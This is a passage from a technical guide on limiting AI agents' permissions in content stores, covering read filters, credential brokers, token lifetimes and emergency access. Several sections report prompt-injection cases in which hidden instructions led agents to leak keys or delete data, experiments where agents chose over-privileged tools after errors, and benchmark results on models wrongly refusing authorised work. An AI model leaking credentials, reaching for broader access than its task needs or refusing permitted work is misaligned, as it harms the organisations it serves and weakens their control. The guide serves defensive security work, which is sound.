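The complaints are best protected in a separate collection, because even a platform with permissions as coarse as Cosmic's can enforce that separation with a separate bucket. Maria can then leave the generator an ordinary annotation, such as "check the second paragraph", without saying who complained.

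On GitHub, the equivalent of a collection is a repository. An administrator can set a filter that limits an agent to one repository, to everything under one owner, or to public repositories only. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that this filter can only narrow the access the workflow's token already gives. The filter defaults to "all", according to GitHub's reference page. A workflow with a broad token and no repository limit can therefore read everything the token reaches.

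The same feature can stop the agent from reading text written by people the project has no reason to trust. In public repositories, GitHub by default shows the agent only content at the "approved" level or above. This removes the untrusted text instead of the private data, but it doesn't suit every job. A workflow that sorts bug reports from the public has to read what strangers write, and so does a generator that checks web sources.

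An organisation can instead separate jobs that read public material from jobs that read private material. *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a guide from Aident AI, which sells connections for agents, recommends never giving one agent both text from strangers and tools for reading private repositories. In the encyclopedia, one run could read web pages and published articles, and a second run, with no web access, could read editors' complaints.

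The separation fails if the public run passes free text to the private one, because that text can contain a hidden instruction. The public run should pass on only an article ID and a label from a fixed list, such as `source-unavailable`. A program between the two can reject anything else.

Limits on what an agent can publish complement these limits on what it can read. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma recommends giving agents the minimum permissions and restricting what they can post publicly. A write job could, for example, reject a draft that contains a phone number, but it would miss the same number spelled out in words. Keeping the number out of the agent's reach is therefore a stronger safeguard.

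### Sanity's read-only agent endpoint

Sanity offers an address, or endpoint, through which agents can read content but cannot change it. Sanity's *Content access and security* describes how an administrator fixes what the agent can read before it sends any query:

1. The agent's runtime connects with an organisation token, a credential separate from the project tokens that Sanity's robots use. The smallest permission that works is "Context Viewer".
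2. The administrator has attached one or more sources to the endpoint, such as a dataset.
3. A filter limits which documents in that dataset the agent can read. Without one, the agent can read the whole dataset.

For the annotator, the filter might be:

`_type == "article" && status == "published"`

Sanity applies the filter on its own servers, so no instruction in the conversation can widen it. The runtime can narrow it by adding a second condition to the endpoint's address. For example, if every article had a batch number, the runtime could add `batch == 118`. Sanity then returns only documents that meet both the filter and this condition, much as an AWS session gets only the permissions that appear in both of its lists. The runtime has to set the address itself, because a model that could choose the address could leave out the second condition.

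Once the agent has connected, Sanity reads the dataset with its own credential, not the agent's token. Two agents with different tokens therefore see the same documents through the same endpoint, unless their addresses add different conditions. An organisation that wants to enforce different read access for the annotator and the generator should give each its own endpoint and filter.

Any caller who can connect can request unpublished versions of articles, including drafts. The filter above may not exclude drafts, because a draft of a published article usually starts as a copy with the same status. Sanity advises against attaching a dataset with sensitive unpublished content. The encyclopedia could instead attach a second dataset containing only copies of published articles.

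Sanity also checks the token's access only once, on the agent's first request. If it cannot complete the check, Sanity blocks the connection, which is the safer choice. But a single check falls short of Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system should check every request. An administrator should test whether an open connection keeps working after the token's access is withdrawn.

Agents can also follow references from one document to another, so another useful test is to link a permitted article to a forbidden document and ask for the document's text through the link. The filter has no effect on some endpoints, which serve Sanity's "Knowledge Bases" instead of querying datasets directly. For those endpoints, the administrator can only choose which Knowledge Bases to include.

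### What narrow reading costs

Suppose the Suez Canal article gives the opening year as 1869 and the biography of the canal's developer gives 1896. An annotator that checks for contradictions has to read both. If it can read only batch 118, which contains the article, it will miss the error because the biography is in batch 40.

If batches are chosen at random, this will happen nearly every time. The chance that any one related article falls in the same batch is 199 in 39,999, or about 0.5%. Even if an article has five related ones, the chance that the annotator can see any of them is only about 2.5%.

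The scheduler can reduce the problem by grouping articles on the same subject. It can also let the annotator read more articles than it can write to. If each article in the batch has five related articles outside it, the annotator needs to read at most 200 + 1,000 = 1,200 articles, or 3% of the encyclopedia, and can still label only the original 200.

The encyclopedia could reasonably let the annotator read every published article, because a leak of public text does no harm, though each additional article might contain a hidden instruction. The choice is harder at a law firm, where an annotator that compares one client's contract with similar ones has to read other clients' contracts and could copy a confidential clause into its notes. The firm might accept a less accurate annotator that reads one client's files at a time. To measure the lost accuracy, the firm could plant contradictions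 in test documents and count how many the annotator finds with and without access to other clients' files.

### How a credential reaches the model

A credential is also text, and an agent that can read the place where someone stored it can read the credential. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file. Credentials reach models by other routes too:

| Place | How the credential gets there | Why the agent reads it |
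|---|---|---|
| File | A developer saves it with a program's settings | The agent is looking for another setting |
| Environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts | The hosting platform supplies it | The agent lists the variables to diagnose an error |
| Log | A program records a complete request, including the token | The agent wants to know why the request failed |
| Tool output | A tool repeats the failed request in its error message | The runtime passes the message to the model |

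*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the environment variables on the computer and leaked working passwords.

Hiding the variables from only some of an agent's tools can leave them readable by the others. Microsoft found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the coding agent inside automated GitHub jobs, could remove secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, but the agent's file-reading tool ran without this protection and could still reach them. In Microsoft's test, a hidden instruction led the agent to reveal the key for its paid access to the model, and GitHub's automatic scanner for leaked secrets did not detect the key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the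 files involved on 5 May.

Leaked secrets are common even without such attacks. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports figures from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2025 and found that AI-assisted code leaked them at twice the rate of code by human developers. The count depends on what GitGuardian's software recognises as a secret and does not show how many still worked.

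People also paste keys into chats. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe how the system may then copy the key into the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, generated code and error messages. Deleting the original message leaves these copies in place, so the owner has to replace the key. ("Tokens" in the title means the fragments of text that a language model processes, not credentials.)

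### The credential broker

A **credential broker** is a trusted program that holds the credential and makes the authenticated call for the agent. The agent knows only the name of a connection. When the annotator saves a label, the process is as follows:

1. An administrator has stored the content store's token in the broker under the name `annotations-store`, together with the store's web address.
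2. The annotator asks the broker to save a label through `annotations-store`.
3. The broker checks that the annotator may use this connection and that the request is going to the stored address.
4. The broker adds the token to the request and sends it.
5. The broker returns the store's reply to the annotator.

The encyclopedia's runtime keeps tokens away from the model, but an agent that can run its own code or read files on the runtime's machine may find the tokens there. A broker on a separate machine removes that risk, and GitHub likewise keeps secrets outside the agent's container. A key-bound token protects against a thief who copies only the token, but the signing key is still on the runtime's machine.

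The broker must also remove secrets from replies. Otherwise, an error message from the store that repeats the request would return the token to the agent in step 5.

### A test of one broker

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran two experiments in the isolated environment where the product runs agents' code, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, a source of economic data. In each, they used a fixed series of tests to look for the credential and to try to make the broker send it to the wrong place. They had specified the expected result of every test beforehand.

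| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Make an authenticated request to GitHub | Succeeded, although the code held no credential |
| Search the 20 environment variables | No credential |
| Look in 12 usual locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Send requests to three sites that repeat whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Send a request to OpenAI, which neither connection covered | OpenAI answered that authentication was missing |
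| Contact two cloud addresses that issue credentials to machines | No answer within six seconds |

All 16 scored tests gave the expected result. The successful GitHub request matters because an environment with no network access would have passed most of the other tests.

FRED rejected the broker's request because the broker put the key in the request's header, and FRED requires it in the web address. The failure exposed nothing, and the researchers scored it separately from the security tests. But it shows that storing a credential safely doesn't ensure that the broker will use it correctly, so an administrator should test each connection before an agent depends on it.

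These results are a useful check that the design can work, but they are weak evidence about how well it resists attack. The researchers tested their own employer's product with a small set of tests they chose. They did not run a standard set of prompt injection attacks, which they name as the most valuable next step. They also did not test a connected service that an attacker has taken over, or redirects, in which a site forwards a request to another address. They did not verify how the product encrypts its stored credentials.

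### What a broker cannot prevent

A broker can prevent an agent from revealing a secret, but a misled agent can still use the connection. For example, a hijacked generator could send the broker requests to save 200 false drafts, and the broker would add the correct token to every request.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own ratings of several threats. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. The scores are judgements, not measurements:

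| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| An agent finds a credential where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Text the agent reads misleads it | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The last score falls least because the broker does not change what the credential allows. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker, the agent could not have found it in a file. But if the agent had also had a connection for managing domains that used the same token, it could still have asked the broker to delete the production volume.

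The broker therefore has to check both the action the agent requests and the connection it names. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the destination, request type, document and request volume, and requiring approval for deletion and publication. The small service that limits the generator to drafts in its current batch already makes such checks.

A short token lifetime gives little protection against a hijacked agent that works through a broker, because the broker renews the credential whenever it expires. The encyclopedia should therefore close each connection when the agent's run ends.

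Brokers also concentrate credentials in one place. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored for their applications, and advised affected customers to replace them. A broker's administrators need a way to replace every credential quickly, and each stored credential should permit only what its connection requires.

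## Measured benefits and operating costs

Narrowing an agent's permissions takes work, which is worthwhile only if agents would otherwise misuse the extra access. Recent experiments have measured how often agents misuse it, how many attacks narrower permissions stop, and how much legitimate work those permissions obstruct.

### How often agents use more access than a task needs

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had ordinary permissions, and three had broader ones, such as permission to write directly to a database and skip its usual checks. The first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions.

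The researchers counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failed calls made agents more likely to use a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

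Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged runs. One small Qwen model became much better at refusing such requests, but the share of its runs that were over-privileged rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The tasks were all legitimate, so the model had no harmful requests to refuse.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They also ran it without the errors on two small Qwen models, which then used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. With the errors, the over-privileged rates were 56.6% and 63.4%.

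They also tried two remedies together: an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work, and a label on each tool showing how much access it gave. The table shows the five larger models:

| Model | Used a powerful tool: no guidance | With both remedies | Finished without one: no guidance | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
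| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

One task was to publish a single article. Without guidance, Qwen3.5 tried an ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching to a powerful one. With both remedies, it retried the first tool, and it worked. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported that it could not finish, which is safe but leaves the article unpublished.

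Newer models have the same tendency. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without telling them how much access each tool gave. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes the result as substantial over-privilege.

These rates do not predict how often an agent would overreach in a real content store, because the researchers put a needlessly powerful tool in every task, and an administrator can leave such tools out. The encyclopedia's generator has no permission to publish, so it cannot fall back on publishing directly when saving a draft fails. The runtime should also retry temporary errors itself, so that the model never has to decide how to get around them.

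### What a correctly scoped token blocks

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what happens when a misled model has a token with narrow permissions. The experiment tested five small models, running on a local computer, in 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In a typical scenario, the user asks for a summary of a file, and the model reads text containing an instruction to delete the file.

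Hagverdiyev recorded the request each model made after reading the hidden instruction, then sent that request to the service under four arrangements. One used a broad token. The other three used narrow permissions: a plain token, a token tied to a key, and a token checked by a separate policy program. Because the request was identical each time, any difference in the outcome came from the permissions.

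The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The service carried out 1,649 of them with the broad token and none with the narrow permissions. With the narrow permissions, it still accepted all 2,463 tool requests that the tasks permitted.

A working access check should produce this zero, because Hagverdiyev had written the right permissions for every scenario beforehand. The experiment confirms that a store can keep a misled model within its permissions, but it did not measure how well an organisation would write those permissions or whether the agents finished their tasks. After a refusal, each model got one more turn and made an acceptable next move in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

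In an earlier trial, an agent with a narrow token made the same legitimate payment twice. The token restricted which payment the agent could make but not how often. In the encyclopedia, the cap on changes per run limits such repetition.

### Working out permissions from the task

The annotator can keep one fixed permission set, but an agent that does varied work needs different permissions for each task. Three research projects have tried to derive those permissions automatically.

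*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 synthetic office tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. A small language model learned from 500 of the tasks and predicted the permissions for the other 100. The baseline gave every agent all 15 permissions. Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced this access by 27.9%, weighted by risk. Also limiting them to the permissions predicted for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

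Some of that 84.4% was access the agents needed. The agent lost at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, working from six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. All the tasks were legitimate, so the experiment did not measure how many attacks the system would stop.

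Limiting permissions by role should achieve more in the encyclopedia than it did in Noyan's departments, because each agent has only one job. The permission table has 13 possible permissions, four for each of three collections plus one for publishing. The annotator has four of them and the generator has five, so their roles alone remove 69% and 62% of the possible access. These figures give every permission equal weight, so they are not directly comparable with Noyan's.

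*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact calls a task permits. A language model on each server translates the user's request into a short program, and ordinary code turns the program into rules. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the rules allow a payment of $100 to the right account. If the agent tries to pay $101, the server asks the user first.

The researchers tested 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from those tasks, for example by changing the recipient. The system stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about each. When the task descriptions were complete, all 100 tasks ran without a question. With the original wording, only 71 did, because the others left out details, such as which channels were "necessary" for a new colleague. The system would similarly ask Maria which articles she meant if she told the generator to revise the Suez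 Canal article "and related ones".

Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per server. With one server, a full pass of 200 batches would cost the encyclopedia at most $7.60. The test tasks were mostly clear and self-contained, so translation may be less reliable on messier requests.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; latest version May 2026) lets permissions change while the agent works. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A logic program then checks whether each update would allow anything new. Updates that would do so need someone's approval, while the rest take effect at once.

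On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with hidden instructions planted in the data, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without the system and 1.0% with it. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second collection, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both results are for a simulated careless user who approves every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of rule updates needed approval.

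A simpler defence, which removed whole tools that the task did not seem to need, stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work. It could only allow a tool entirely or remove it. A single yes-or-no permission to "update drafts" has the same weakness, so this result supports limiting the generator by article as well as by action.

| Experiment | Attacks or unwanted actions | Legitimate work |
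|---|---|---|
| Hagverdiyev: permissions written by hand | 1,649 carried out with a broad token, none with narrow ones | No permitted request refused |
| Noyan: permissions predicted for each task | Not tested | 23% of tasks lost a permission they needed |
| Sharma and colleagues: exact calls derived from the task | All 634 stopped, pending the user's answer | Extra question in 29 of 100 tasks as originally worded, none when fully worded |
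| Shi and colleagues: rules that change during the task | Success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo | About as many tasks completed; 6% of rule updates needed approval |

In all three projects that tested it, blocking unwanted actions was easier than preserving legitimate work. Legitimate work suffered mainly when a model had to guess what the task required or when the user had not said what it required.

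### How far the results carry over to content stores

The experiments mostly used office tasks, but the results on actions and document IDs should carry over well to production content, because a store that checks whether the generator may update article 117 performs the same check as a service that decides whether an agent may delete a particular file.

The results on attacks probably overstate the protection an encyclopedia would get. A rule can check the amount and recipient of a payment, but not whether a new paragraph is true. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not address attacks that affect only the text an agent produces. A misleading summary does a bank much less harm than a stolen payment, but an attacker targeting an encyclopedia may simply want to get a false sentence into a permitted draft.

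The measured benefit also depends on the model. The main *Progent* results used GPT-4o, which is now old. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. As models get better at ignoring hidden instructions, narrow permissions will prevent fewer attacks, but they will still limit what successful attacks can do.

The over-privileged tool tests are the only ones here with a separate category for media tasks. In the October 2026 rerun, media tasks had the highest average rate of over-privileged runs, at 32%, compared with 24% for healthcare. This is a reason for publishers to withhold powerful tools, but the tests used simulations with six tools each, and a newsroom's system is far more complex.

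None of these experiments measured what it costs to run such controls for a year. The estimates below therefore use the encyclopedia's numbers, which an organisation should replace with its own.

### Writing permission sets and handling false refusals

The work of maintaining permissions grows with the number of agents times the number of collections. The encyclopedia has three identities and three collections, so its permission table has nine rows. Adding one identity and one collection would bring it to 16. A platform with 40 agent roles and 25 collections would have 1,000 rows. If an administrator needs ten minutes to check each row by hand, nine rows take an hour and a half and 1,000 take about four working weeks. A large organisation therefore has to automate the tests that attempt forbidden actions.

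Organisations often skip the work of limiting permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

A permission set that is too narrow causes false refusals, in which the store blocks legitimate work. In the encyclopedia, this is usually a one-time problem. If the annotator lacks permission to read a new `sources` collection, the first batch will fail, and one correction fixes all 200. Varied work needs more corrections. If an organisation gave its agents 100 different tasks a week and 23% of the tasks lost a necessary permission, as in Noyan's test, someone would have to sort out 23 tasks, which would take almost four hours at ten minutes each.

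An administrator can find many of these problems in advance by running the new permissions in what Noyan calls observe-only mode. The system records the requests it would have refused but still allows them. The old, broader access stays in place during the trial, so the trial needs an end date.

The model itself can also refuse permitted work. *SudoBench* (2026) gives models pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. In one group of tests, which labelled the source of each instruction, the models correctly refused about 91% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 58% of the authorised ones. When given fuller information about permissions, they carried out 54% of the authorised requests and more often claimed, wrongly, that an authorisation was missing. The store's log can distinguish the two kinds of refusal, because it contains a 403 error when the store refuses a request but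 no request when the model refuses.

Asking a person to approve every extra permission is a poor substitute for setting the permissions correctly. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably reasonable, but the figure is also consistent with users approving requests automatically, a habit that could also undermine editors' reviews of drafts.

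### Stalled runs when the token service fails

The disruption from an outage at the token service depends heavily on how long its tokens last. Suppose the service fails for 30 minutes while 200 agents that started at different times are working.

With ten-minute tokens renewed after eight minutes, an agent's token has an average of six minutes left when the outage begins. The agent then waits an average of 24 minutes for the outage to end. Together, the 200 agents lose 200 × 24 = 4,800 minutes, or 80 hours, of work.

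When agents renew one-hour tokens after 48 minutes, each token has between 12 and 60 minutes left. Only the 37.5% of agents whose tokens have less than 30 minutes left have to stop. They wait nine minutes on average and lose about 11 hours in total.

If programs lose 80 hours waiting, the only result may be that a batch of labels arrives later. A delay matters more when it keeps the publisher from correcting a false statement about a living person. Editors therefore need to be able to change a live article under their own accounts, through a login system that does not depend on the agents' token service.

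When the outage begins, the runtime should pause the agent instead of passing the error to the model. It should also wait a little longer after each failed attempt, so that 200 agents don't overwhelm the service as it restarts.

Even during a half-hour outage, administrators may be tempted to restore everyone's access by issuing a permanent, broad token, which can then remain valid for years.

### Debugging across several identities

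When an agent fails to save a draft, there are more places to look for the cause than when a single program with one password fails. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent system may separate the model that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. Any of these can be the cause.

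In the encyclopedia, the pattern of failures usually narrows the search:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Error 401 on every request, even with a new token | The store's clock is more than ten minutes fast |
| Error 401 partway through a run | The runtime failed to renew the token |
| Error 403 on every run of one agent | Its role lacks a permission |
| Error 403 on a few articles | The articles are outside the batch |
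| Error 403 only on runs that Maria started | Maria lacks the permission herself |
| No error, but a citation has disappeared | The generator could not see the source |

Clock errors become more noticeable as token lifetimes get shorter. If the store's clock is three minutes fast, a one-hour token still lasts 57 minutes, but a ten-minute token lasts only seven, so it expires before the runtime renews it at eight minutes.

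Because every log entry includes the run number, an investigator can put the events of run 118 in order across all these programs. The token service should also record which permissions it removed from a request and why. Otherwise, the store's log will contain only a refusal, and the investigator won't know whether the agent never requested the permission or was denied it.

The extra checks take little time. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, a typical request took about two milliseconds with either a broad token or a plain narrow one, and 14 to 24 milliseconds with a separate policy program. For a batch of 600 requests, the separate program would add at most about 13 seconds. Commit-time checks add less than a millisecond to each change.

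### Emergency access

Strict permissions can also keep out the people who need to repair the system. If the token service's signing key is stolen, or a mistaken rule locks out every administrator, someone needs a way in that does not rely on the broken part. Engineers call this a "break-glass" account, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. A reasonable arrangement for the encyclopedia is:

1. Two people each have an emergency account on the content store, with a login that is independent of the token service.
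2. Each keeps the credential on a physical security key in a locked place, where no agent can read it.
3. Using either account immediately alerts the other administrators.
4. After the emergency, an administrator replaces the credential, and a second person reviews everything the account did.
5. Every few months, someone tests that both accounts still work.

A thief or a dishonest employee could do great damage with one of these powerful accounts. Having two doubles that risk but avoids depending on one person who may be asleep or on holiday.

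Agents should never have emergency access. If an agent needs an additional permission to finish an urgent job, the administrator should grant only that permission, with an end time. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose automating this, so that extra access expires and the agent returns to a small basic set of permissions. Their design is untested, but many systems already allow an expiry date on a temporary permission, which works even if everyone forgets about the permission after the emergency.

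Emergency access also includes being able to get help. Grigorev had to buy a higher level of support from Amazon while his course platform was down. An organisation should find out in advance how to reach its provider at night and what the provider can restore.

### Three set-ups

The right set of controls depends on how many agents an organisation runs, how varied their work is and who is available to fix problems. The table compares three organisations that each use an annotator, a generator and a publisher:

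| | Two-person team | Newsroom | Large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Separate keys; no agent can delete or publish; version history and an outside backup | Confidential notes out of the agents' reach; staged changes; human approval; a separate route for urgent corrections | Token service with a standby; tokens for each batch; caps; automated denial tests; shared run numbers in logs |
| Can wait | Its own token service; an identity for each run; a credential broker | Tokens for single articles; tokens that pass through chains of agents | Permissions that a model works out for each task |
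| Longer-lived, narrow token | For saving drafts | For labelling during a major event | For reading public articles |

Suppose two people run a help site with 300 articles on a hosted platform. Neither is a security specialist, and nobody is on duty at night. They can take the most important steps in a day or two: give the annotator a key that can't write to articles, let the generator write only to a separate drafts collection, and publish by hand. If the platform can't separate these permissions, they can use separate buckets or datasets. They should also check that they can restore an old article and a complete backup.

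For this team, a 30-day token that can only save drafts is better than a ten-minute token from a service they built themselves, because they would have to protect, update, monitor and repair that service. A thief with the 30-day token could ruin the drafts but not the site. The team should keep the token in the hosting platform's secrets store, not in an ordinary file.

Teams should use short-lived tokens if their platform supplies them. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that lasts one hour and covers only named repositories, so a team that keeps its articles in Git doesn't have to build anything. Teams should also compare what each token permits before choosing one. Contentful's app tokens last only ten minutes but allow every action in an environment, so a longer-lived token that can only save drafts could do much less harm.

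A newsroom has more people and confidential material, and its work is urgent. It should first keep notes about sources in a collection that no agent can read. It should then stage changes and require an editor's approval for anything readers will see. An editor correcting a dangerous mistake should be able to bypass both the agents and the publisher.

The newsroom can probably get one-hour tokens from its cloud provider. It doesn't need a separate token for each article at first, as long as agents can write only drafts and labels. Its tasks vary more than the encyclopedia's, so false refusals will be more common. It should define a few standard jobs, such as tagging, summarising and checking quotations, and give each a fixed set of permissions. Someone on every shift needs to know how to stop an agent and how to publish without one.

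On election night, an outage at the token service could stop the tagging agent, and readers would have trouble finding results for their area. The newsroom could issue that agent a 12-hour token in advance. The token should only let the agent add labels from a fixed list to that night's stories, so someone who stole it could mislabel stories but not change a result. An administrator should cancel the token in the morning, even though it will expire on its own.

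A large platform with millions of documents and thousands of agent runs can't rely on people to notice a problem in time. One mistaken instruction could affect every run, so the platform needs a cap on total changes across all runs as well as a cap for each run. It has enough engineers to operate a token service and enough agents to make one worthwhile. The service needs a standby copy in another location, because an outage would stop thousands of runs.

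Token lifetime also depends on the supplier. Okta, which sells identity services, sets a five-minute minimum for access tokens, including those for AI agents, though it plans to lower the minimum for agents. A platform that wants one-minute tokens would have to use another service or build its own. For most batches, that effort is better spent narrowing the token's scope.

The platform can wait to try permissions that a model generates for each task until its fixed roles are reliable. It could then let the model narrow an agent's access automatically but require a person to approve any expansion, as in *Progent*. If 10,000 runs a day each produced one permission update and only 6% of those needed approval, reviewers would still receive 600 requests a day.

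A program that copies public articles into the search index is a good candidate for a longer-lived token. It has no model to mislead, and anyone who stole the token could only read articles that are already public. A token that lasts a week would keep search up to date during an outage of several hours. The publisher should not get this exception, because its token can change every live article.
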